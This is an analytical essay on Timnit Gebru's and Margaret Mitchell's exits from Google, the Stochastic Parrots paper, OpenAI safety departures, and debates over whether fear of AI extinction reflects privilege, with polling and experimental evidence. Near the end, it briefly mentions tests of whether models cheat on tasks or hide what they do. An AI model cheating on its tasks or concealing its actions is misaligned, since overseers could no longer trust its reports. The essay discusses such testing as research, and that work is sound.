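When the team wanted to hire social scientists, it advertised the jobs openly and received 300 applications. Members read them all by hand, because recruiters might have screened out certain groups, and eventually hired two.

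The team had a reputation as one of the most diverse in AI, but nobody has published its make-up by gender or race. There are more figures for the wider organisation, though most come from Gebru. She said that she was the first Black woman to become a research scientist at Google and that only two others had followed. She also said that women made up 14% of Google Research's hires but 39% of Bengio's.

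### What the paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models, which learn to predict text, were becoming too big. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

The paper's first objection was to the carbon emissions from developing large language models. One experiment it cites emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That experiment included an automated search for a good model design, so it used far more energy than training a typical model of the time. Bender and colleagues argued that the people most exposed to climate change, such as residents of the Maldives, were among the least likely to benefit from models built mainly for English.

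They also argued that a huge dataset can still represent a narrow set of people. The training text for GPT-2, an OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filters can narrow the data further. One dataset left out any page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which probably removed a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much data as a team could afford to document.

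The title "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, and may trust text that nobody takes responsibility for. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The claim about meaning now looks weakest, because later models solve problems that seem out of reach for a system that only recombines phrases. The paper's arguments about cost, data and documentation don't depend on that claim.

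### Gebru's exit

On 19 November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply to the feedback. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

Gebru responded with conditions for staying at Google. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they changed nothing. Google ended her employment on 2 December.

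Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both that email and the one Dean sent to staff the next day. The two sides disagree on three main points.

| Point | Gebru's account | Google's account |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Over 30 researchers received the draft for comment, and the policy and public relations staff knew of it before she wrote it | Reviewers had one day before the deadline, when the rule was two weeks |
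| Quality | The draft had 128 references, and she sought comments from likely critics | It ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias |
| Exit | Google fired her | She said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and it accepted her resignation |

Both accounts of the review could be true. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, later cited a finding by Google employees that nearly half of papers got approval within a day of their deadline. If so, Google had a two-week rule but often ignored it, and the question is why the rule mattered for this paper.

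The published paper has 158 references and discusses smaller, more efficient models, but it doesn't show whether Dean was right about the draft's quality, because its authors were still revising it in January 2021. Even if he was right, authors can usually fix missing references by revising. Gebru said she had asked what to change and received only another order to retract.

Dean wrote that Gebru had offered to "work on an end date" if Google refused her conditions, including that it name everyone who had contributed to the review. Google instead cut off her account immediately, and she learned of it from the people she managed. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers had called her message to the women's list inconsistent with a manager's duties. That sounds more like a reason to dismiss her than to accept a resignation, although Google could have meant it only to explain why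 she had to leave right away.

The protest letter accused Google of racism, research censorship and retaliation. KUNC (2020) reported that more than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed it by the evening of 3 December. By 15 December, it had been signed by over 2,600 employees, about 2% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 4,300 others.

The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note in the paper, it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer required it. Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), list all seven, including Mitchell and three other Google researchers.

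### Mitchell and the later departures

Google suspended Mitchell's access to its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. She said she had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data, in a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, feared retaliation for her activism (Kahn, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, 2021).

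Both accounts can be true, since someone who copies emails to prove discrimination may break a security rule by doing so. Determining whether Google was retaliating would require knowing how it treated other employees who copied similar files, which Google has not published.

On the day Google fired Mitchell, chief executive Sundar Pichai sent staff an email in which the head of research admitted that the company should have handled Gebru's exit more sensitively. Pichai also promised to grade executives on diversity goals. The company had just put its AI ethics teams under Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives, in a reorganisation that moved the Ethical AI team away from Bengio.

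Samy Bengio resigned in April 2021. His email to staff mentioned only "other exciting opportunities", according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. Many people saw his exit as a protest because he had defended Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but he did not describe it as one.

Hanna and Dylan Baker, an engineer on the team, left in February 2022 and published their reasons in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). They praise their team and condemn the company. Hanna describes senior managers shouting at colleagues who pointed out harm to a marginalised group, and calls Google a "white tech organization" whose ordinary hiring, promotion and review procedures favour white men. Baker writes more about class and contracts. The programme through which Baker joined recruited very diverse groups of graduates but gave them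 lower pay and fixed terms, while the makeup of Google's wider hiring hardly changed.

### The effect on AI ethics

The departures affected FAccT directly, because Gebru had helped found the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs. In early March 2021, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. According to VentureBeat, its organisers judged that taking the money would not serve the community. They kept DeepMind, another Alphabet company, as a sponsor.

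FAccT's steering committee voted on sponsors in 2022 and rejected Google and Meta. But companies still provided 71% of that year's $365,000 in sponsorship, including $75,000 each from DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee might reject only companies with recent scandals and accept otherwise similar ones. A quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences.

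Refusing all company money would have been difficult, because sponsorship covered nearly half of FAccT's costs, including travel grants for people who could not otherwise attend. Barocas and Hildebrandt also doubted that foundations were fully independent, since many get their money from industry fortunes and invest in the same companies.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, with foundation money, to do research outside both companies and universities. She thought universities were as racist and sexist as the technology industry. She wanted legal protection for people who do ethics research at companies, not an end to that research. Africa was one of DAIR's main interests from the start. Hanna and Baker joined her.

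Some of her colleagues went further in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), which argues that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics and cites Google's conduct over the Stochastic Parrots paper as an attempt at censorship. Its main example is a different paper, an audit of hiring software. The software's maker paid for the audit, limited its scope and employed four of the paper's eight authors. Distrust of company money predated the Google case. Researchers had campaigned since 2018 against sponsorship by Palantir, a data company that worked for American immigration authorities.

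The case probably mattered so much because it seemed to connect two complaints. Ethics researchers had already shown that AI systems often work worst for women and Black people. Then a Black woman known for such research lost her job after criticising both Google's technology and its treatment of Black staff. Hanna argues that the same organisational habits produce a hostile workplace and harmful products. On this view, a company that pushes out people from the groups its systems harm loses the people most likely to notice the harm.

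The public identified Gebru with the case too. *The AI Index 2021 Report* lists her departure among the five AI ethics stories that got the most attention in 2020. The illustration for *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) still shows her as one of six faces of the debate, and the caption identifies her by her old job at Google.

Gebru's case shows that a company with a respected ethics team can order its members to withdraw critical research, through a process that hides the reviewers' names. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more to Black women. By Gebru's count, she was one of only three Black women who had been research scientists at Google. If they were a random sample, one forced exit among the three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The case also became famous because it was so dramatic, so it is a poor guide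 to the usual experience of ethics researchers at companies. Widder's 75 interviews, mentioned earlier, are better evidence of that.

### How AI safety researchers responded

AI safety researchers left few public traces in the dispute. The clearest is in the paper's acknowledgements, which thank Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had both worked on policy at OpenAI, for their comments. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Their help shows some friendly contact between the communities, but it doesn't show that either man defended the authors' jobs.

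DeepMind researchers also signed the protest letter, according to Silicon UK's *Support Grows For 'Fired' Google AI Expert*. DeepMind and Google had the same owner, so signing took some courage. Most DeepMind researchers did not work on safety, and the article does not list the signers' teams, so the signatures may not show support from safety researchers.

No AI safety organisation appears to have made a public statement about either departure. This silence is hard to interpret because the field was tiny and nonprofits rarely comment on another employer's staff disputes. Some safety researchers may also have been indifferent, or have agreed with Google. A fairer test would be to compare how often people then working on safety signed the letter with how often mainstream researchers at the same employers did. Most of those mainstream researchers also stayed silent.

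When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about existential risk, Meredith Whittaker, a former organiser of protests at Google, complained that he had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were less existentially serious than his. He was a mainstream machine learning researcher in 2020, so his conduct then is not evidence about the AI safety field. But his answer to CNN fitted a wider criticism that Gebru and others were making of AI safety by 2023.

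### The comparison with OpenAI

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very capable AI, resigned in May and wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded his team, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a claim to valuable shares rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, which stopped requiring such promises after Vox reported on them. In June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and Hinton and Stuart Russell supported them.

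Brundage left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. Others have left since, though not always over catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

Much of the press treated the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as credible whistleblowers, and critics in AI ethics have asked why Gebru's warnings did not get the same respect. The contrast they draw is partly fair, because the safety researchers could move to a rival company founded by people who shared their concerns, while Gebru had to raise money for a new institute. But Gebru also had support, including a protest letter with nearly 7,000 signatures, which no OpenAI departure matched. No one has compared the press coverage systematically.

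Most of the OpenAI researchers resigned, whereas Google fired Mitchell and, on Gebru's account, Gebru too. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to Mitchell's. He worked on Leike's team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The company accused him of leaking information, while he connected his dismissal to a memo he had written criticising its security. He is a white man, and no comparable mass protest followed. Two people are far too few to show the effect of race, gender or research topic, but his case shows that a safety researcher's dismissal can be disputed in much the same way.

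Both groups that left wanted similar protection. Gebru called for whistleblower laws in 2020, and the 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. California's AI safety law of 2025 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The law would probably not have covered Gebru's dispute, because her paper was mostly about bias, energy use and misleading text.

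## The charge that existential risk is a worry of the privileged

When Hinton told CNN that his concerns were more existentially serious than Gebru's and Mitchell's, he faced a criticism that AI ethics researchers had been making since 2016. They argued that people who fear extinction from AI have the luxury of doing so because the harms AI already does mostly fall on others.

### The main texts

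Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, made the charge in a June 2016 New York Times essay about AI's "white guy problem". Her examples of existing harm included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. She suggested that for affluent white men the biggest threat might be a superintelligent machine, but that people who already faced discrimination were living with AI's threats now. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems in use.

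In a November 2022 essay for Wired, Gebru argued that EA, backed by technology billionaires, had drawn researchers towards hypothetical catastrophes and helped to fund the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

The pause letter of March 2023 brought the argument to a much larger audience. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). It urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell made the point about privilege most directly: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters'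 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Later that year, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography in Scientific American as the real threats from AI.

In 2024, Gebru and Torres supported the charge with a historical argument. They trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century through seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of AGI.

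The philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym because the same people were involved in several of the movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main EA organisation, as Torres explains in the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

Some newer texts focus on race, as *Whose Safety?* (2026) does, and others on who sets the agenda for AI policy. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists her memoir and manifesto, *The View from Somewhere*, as forthcoming. A rarer version of the charge concerns masculinity. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, one speaker attributes talk of extinction to men who fear that smarter machines will lower their status.

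These texts combine four claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The people who worry about extinction are privileged. Counting them would test this.
- Their privilege causes the worry. Testing this requires a comparison with less privileged people.
- The worry takes attention and money from present harms. Experiments, budgets and media coverage bear on this.
- Everyone else should therefore discount the worry. This depends partly on whether the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it.

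### Who is worried

The most prominent people worried about existential risk are privileged. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and more than 350 other executives, researchers and professionals signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority (Goudarzi (2023)). Elon Musk's foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The alignment researchers in the 2024 survey were also overwhelmingly male.

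Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of either list of signatories by gender, race or country. The pause letter would be hard to analyse because early versions included fake signatures, including one in Xi Jinping's name.

But most people who worry about extinction have never signed a public statement about it. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Among all American adults, that share would be well over 100 million people.

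Critics of the poll thought its earlier questions might have frightened respondents, because one mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people without those questions. It listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let respondents say that extinction from AI was impossible. Again, 46% were worried about AI, which came fifth on the list, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each.

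The share of respondents worried about extinction was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Only 15% of respondents in the 2026 poll had ever worked in the technology industry. Even if all of them were worried about extinction, they would make up a third of the worried group.

The description of worriers as privileged technologists therefore fits the debate's leaders much better than it fits the public. A critic could reply that the public got the fear from those leaders through the news. Americans are also rich by world standards, so these polls can't show how common the fear is in poorer countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh.

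### How privilege could cause the worry

One argument for the causal claim draws on standpoint theory, which feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1970s onwards. It holds that people's social position affects what they can know. An applicant rejected by a bank's scoring software has more reason to ask how it works than a bank manager whose own loans always go through. People with little power also have to learn how powerful people think, so they may notice mistakes that powerful people miss. People gain this advantage only by comparing their experiences, and it applies only to some subjects.

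Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that software is unlikely to get a wealthy engineer wrongly arrested or cut off his welfare payments, but an AI disaster that affects everybody could still harm him. So when he considers what AI might do to people like him, he thinks of extinction first. His concern can be completely sincere, but nobody corrects him because most of his colleagues are in the same position.

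The charge of privilege is a good explanation of why a community might neglect discrimination, but it is weaker as an argument about extinction. Living with biased software teaches a person about bias, but not about whether a future system will escape human control, which nobody has experienced.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* uses the idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its experience. If "AI risk" comes to mean extinction, people harmed by online disinformation in Kenya may find it harder to get their problem recognised as an AI risk. The article objects to wealthy countries treating extinction as the most important risk, but it doesn't dismiss existential risk.

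Another argument for the causal claim is that donors influence what researchers study, even when everyone involved is honest. A donor who fears extinction pays for fellowships on the subject, and students who need an income apply. Some of them stay, publish and become the experts whom journalists and governments consult, whereas a donor with other concerns would have produced different experts.

AI safety fits this pattern quite well, because Coefficient Giving supplied much of its early money. But most recent safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have no identifiable tie to the field's organisations or funders. Donors may have started the field's growth, but they can't be directly paying for all of it.

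The funding argument also explains something different from the standpoint argument, because money can make a worry influential without being the reason anyone holds it. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth explains how they could build a research field around their concern about AI, but not why they have that concern when many other billionaires don't.

### Dislike of AI and fear of extinction

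If privilege made people fear extinction, men, white people and the rich should fear it more than others do. Many polls report how these groups feel about AI in general, but that is a poor measure of how much they fear extinction. The figures below come from YouGov's 2026 poll and a Morgan Stanley survey of 2,000 consumers in September 2026. *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) describes the Morgan Stanley survey.

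| General view of AI | Men | Women | Income under $50,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect its effects on society to be negative (YouGov) | 40% | 50% | 47% | 37% |
| Feel scared about advances (YouGov) | 19% | 27% | 23% | 22% |
| Positive minus negative views (Morgan Stanley) | +30 | −1 | +7 | +27 |

Women and people on lower incomes are more negative about AI. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) also reports that women are more sceptical of its impact on their lives, and the Shorenstein Center found that they trust it less. Race doesn't follow the same pattern. In YouGov's poll, 48% of white respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 39% of Hispanic and 30% of Black respondents.

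None of this measures fear of extinction, because people dislike AI for many reasons, including scams and misinformation. Among people with negative views in the Morgan Stanley survey, 44% of women and 36% of men didn't want a data centre near their home.

Questions about losing control of AI are closer to the subject. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of likely voters, including 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans, agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. But the statement combines a prediction with a demand, so some people may have agreed mainly with the demand. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation.

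YouGov's poll of 20,810 people is the best test by gender and race, because its question was specifically about extinction. Concern did not differ meaningfully by gender, region or party. Black respondents seemed somewhat more concerned than others, and younger people more concerned than older ones. These comparisons were made by eye, without statistical tests.

The size of the poll makes even a rough comparison useful. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people chosen at random, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about

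1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂).

The margin of error on the gap between men and women is 1.4 percentage points in a survey of about 10,400 men and 10,400 women, and about 6 points in a typical poll of 1,000 people. Differences by race are even harder to measure in a small poll. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes only 55 Hispanic voters, so each figure for that group could be off by about 13 points.

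Other comparisons also fit the causal claim badly. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were worried about extinction from AI, twice the share among people over 65. Young people usually have less money and power, though they have more years ahead of them. In a separate YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end humanity, compared with 41% of all respondents. Familiarity with AI itself made a bigger difference in 2023, when 63% of frequent users were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

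Judging by gender, race and age, privilege probably doesn't make ordinary Americans more afraid of extinction. These comparisons leave out income, the most direct measure of privilege.

They also test a cruder claim than Crawford's, which was about which threat people consider the biggest. Two people can be equally afraid of extinction while only one of them ranks it above discrimination. A better test would ask people to choose between threats. O'Donovan and colleagues did this with researchers, and the small gender gap they found over bias somewhat supports the idea that position affects priorities.

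### People who do not fit

Several signatories of the extinction statement are not white American men. They include James Manyika, a Google executive who was born in Zimbabwe; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who is transgender; the computer scientist Dawn Song; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

But all four are eminent, so they are better counterexamples to a claim about race or gender than to one about professional status. They were also far from a random sample, because the organisers wanted prominent people.

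Some researchers known for work on present harms, such as Kasirzadeh and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, also take future ones seriously. Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, belongs to a working group that considers both present harms and uncertain future hazards urgent, according to VentureBeat.

Some privileged people also reject the worry. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg argued that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention that the Bletchley Park summit gave to doomsday scenarios. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite both men in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. If wealthy people in senior jobs at AI companies can hold either opinion, their wealth and position aren't enough to explain which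 one they hold.

The critics answer that their argument concerns ideologies and institutions, not every individual. Globaia, in its summary of the TESCREAL paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies.

This is a fair answer to a list of exceptions, because a movement can have a racist history and still attract people of every race. But if the argument is about ideology, a headcount of white men can't settle it either. The critics would need to show that particular beliefs lead people to particular decisions, such as what to build or fund.

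In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that the TESCREAL label is useful for this. Brennan describes it as a name for a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether it is informative. One problem is that it covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it, so readers can't tell from the label which side someone is on.

### Does the worry distract from present harms?

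"Distraction" can mean that individuals care less about present harms, or that institutions do less about them. The best evidence concerns individuals.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In later experiments, they also rated how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

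The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This gives some support to the idea that prominent people who worry about extinction spread their fear through the news. But participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Extinction headlines had inconsistent effects on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the perceived ability of AI to cause such harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of the harms' seriousness by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts.

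Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point fall just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). They then ran a larger experiment with 4,800 people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.45). That result implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.42 points is therefore unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

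These are strong results about a narrow question. Participants read a few headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Rating scales also let people raise one concern without lowering another, which a legislature with time for only one AI bill can't do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

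Polls suggest that public concern about different harms can rise together. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans worried about extinction rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose by 5. In 2026, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% about deepfakes and 37% about AI reinforcing social biases.

Fear of extinction also has little influence on voters' priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves roughly 2% who did both, so most of the 6% had some other reason to care about AI.

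As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument about institutions, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to regulate future systems instead of present ones. They examine each step and find little evidence for these effects. ChatGPT's success, for instance, could explain both the boom in investment and the growth of concern about extinction. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

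One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers can check the paper's examples, but these don't prove much. Newsom's decisions show that a politician can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much he would have done if nobody had talked about it. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a limited budget on cleaning training data, which may do little to prevent a loss of control.

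Evidence on money and media attention is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that Google searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Hoes and Gilardi, by contrast, cite research which found that alarmist British headlines about AI often drew on existential themes. Both analyses date from 2023, before safety funding reached its present level.

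Safety now receives far more philanthropic money than ethics, judging by the largest funders on each side, but that doesn't mean safety took the money from ethics. If safety funding rises from $100 million to $400 million while ethics funding rises from $50 million to $100 million, the ethics share of the total falls from 33% to 20%, although ethics researchers have twice as much money as before. Safety has taken money from ethics only if some of its donors would otherwise have given to ethics, and donors who came to AI through EA might well have given to work on malaria or pandemics instead.

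However, people are scarcer than money. A talented student who accepts a safety fellowship can't spend that year auditing welfare software, so Gebru's complaint about recruitment is more plausible than a general claim about budgets. Researchers could test her complaint by asking fellowship applicants what they would do if rejected, then checking what the rejected applicants did.

### When the origin of a belief matters

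Even if privilege does cause the worry, that doesn't make the worry mistaken. To think it does is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. Researchers now use them to prove racial discrimination, and Galton's racism doesn't make their results wrong.

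The critics can reasonably reply that it matters what influenced experts' judgement, because nobody can observe how often advanced AI causes extinction and so most people rely on that judgement. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it should matter. If an expert would warn of extinction with probability a when the danger is real and probability b when it is not, hearing the warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by a/b.

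Take someone who starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and suppose a is 80%:

- If b is 20%, the warning multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to about 17%.
- If the expert's background makes a false alarm more likely, so that b is 60%, the probability rises only to about 7%.
- If b is also 80%, the expert would be equally likely to warn either way, and the probability stays at 5%.

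Even in the last case, the listener goes back to 5%, not to zero. Discovering that a warning came from prejudice or self-interest cancels its value as evidence, but doesn't show that the danger is unreal. By the same reasoning, hundreds of signatures are much weaker evidence if the signatories share the same training, friends and funders than if they reached their views independently.

Who raises a concern matters less when other people can check the evidence. In 2016, the case for existential risk consisted mainly of philosophical arguments, and readers had to trust somebody's judgement about whether those arguments applied to real machines. Researchers can now test whether a model cheats on its tasks or hides what it is doing, and a sceptic can rerun the experiment. People must still judge what small failures in these tests imply for much more capable systems, so the critics' question still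 has some force.

How much attention a danger deserves also depends on how bad it would be. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, argues that people should need less evidence to take a possible disaster seriously if it would be enormous. On that view, a listener who ignores every expert and keeps their estimate of the risk at 5% should still want research on the problem. But many other speculative disasters would also meet that lower standard, and somebody has to choose which to study. For AI, a few wealthy donors have had an unusually large say in that choice.

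## The charge that AI ethics is narrow

Critics say AI ethics researchers are too alike to judge their subject well, which is much the same complaint those researchers make about AI safety. Some people at FAccT describe an American echo chamber, and others think companies have too much influence there. Critics to the left of the field find much of the research timid about racism and inequality. Some machine learning researchers, EA writers and American officials think the field puts left-wing politics ahead of science.

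### Complaints from inside FAccT

Laufer and colleagues asked FAccT affiliates for the most important criticisms of the conference's research, and 42 people answered. Several thought the research failed to address the real problems of people harmed by AI systems, and one of them blamed an echo chamber. Another wrote that discussions assumed familiarity with values and ways of talking that are prominent in the US but much less so elsewhere.

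Respondents also disagreed about politics. One objected to people viewing research through an "ideological prism", and another had heard members speak of engineers with "true disdain". Others thought the research was too cautious because researchers kept making small improvements to technologies without asking whether anyone should use them. They also warned of "fair-washing", in which a narrow definition of fairness makes an existing practice look acceptable.

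Laufer and colleagues don't report how many people made each complaint, so we can't tell how common any of them is. The complaints about an echo chamber and about disdain for engineers each rest on one person's remark. The complaint about American values has better support, because Americans also dominate general fairness research and the data that FAccT papers use.

### Corporate influence

Some respondents wanted FAccT to give fewer important positions to company researchers, and one wrote that some questions are hard to ask inside a company. Young and colleagues developed this concern into an argument about "manufactured consensus". They argue that because FAccT publishes company-funded studies alongside critical scholarship, outsiders may think the whole field agrees on a technical, apolitical kind of AI ethics, and that critics who publish there also lend their credibility to studies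 they would never endorse.

Their main example is the audit of hiring software mentioned earlier. The company, Pymetrics, scores job applicants by how closely their answers resemble those of an employer's successful workers. The auditors checked the software against an American guideline called the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should pass. The software met this standard.

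Young and colleagues object that Pymetrics chose a very narrow definition of fairness and later advertised its product as independently audited. They also doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This is a reasonable worry about which results get published, but it doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, and the auditors disclosed the funding and the limits of their work. The claim that Pymetrics exploited FAccT's approval is weaker, because the company post that Young and colleagues cite is dated May 2020, the year before the paper appeared at FAccT.

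Evidence from other fields makes the general worry plausible. Young and colleagues cite reviews of medical research that found company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that only one in five papers disclosed ties to industry. When the researchers counted the ties of reviewers and editors as well as authors, only one in five was likely to have been free of such ties. Research with industry ties also favoured certain topics.

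*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by Big Tech were more influential and more insular than others, but it covered prominent AI conferences in general. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there is little research on how companies' involvement affects academic conferences.

Companies' presence at FAccT is well documented, but their effect on its findings isn't. FAccT began publishing more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, so researchers could now check whether company-funded papers reach conclusions more favorable to companies than other papers on the same subject do. Young and colleagues want a funding register for all of computing, and a conference where activists and advocates might be the majority.

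### Do the papers discuss the people who are harmed?

Criticism from further left has more data behind it. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, collected all 535 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021 and analysed 526 of them. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion, then rated it on three measures:

- Concreteness: a concrete paper deals with a real application or particular people, while an abstract one treats fairness or harm as a general principle, a thought experiment or an equation.
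- Disparity: a paper is "strong" if AI's unequal effects are its main subject, "medium" if it discusses them substantially, "weak" if it only mentions them, and "agnostic" if it doesn't mention AI's effects on people at all. "Inadequate" papers handle the subject naively or in a way that could make inequality worse.
- Explicitness: a strong, medium or weak paper is explicit if it names the groups that suffer.

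About 52% of the papers were concrete. In their treatment of disparity, 40% were agnostic, 31% weak and 17% medium, and the remaining 12% or so were either strong or inadequate. Among the strong papers, 89% named the groups affected, compared with 76% of the medium papers and 38% of the weak ones. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the field's treatment of marginalised groups was shallow but improving. Agnostic papers fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while medium and strong papers together rose from 12% to 37%.

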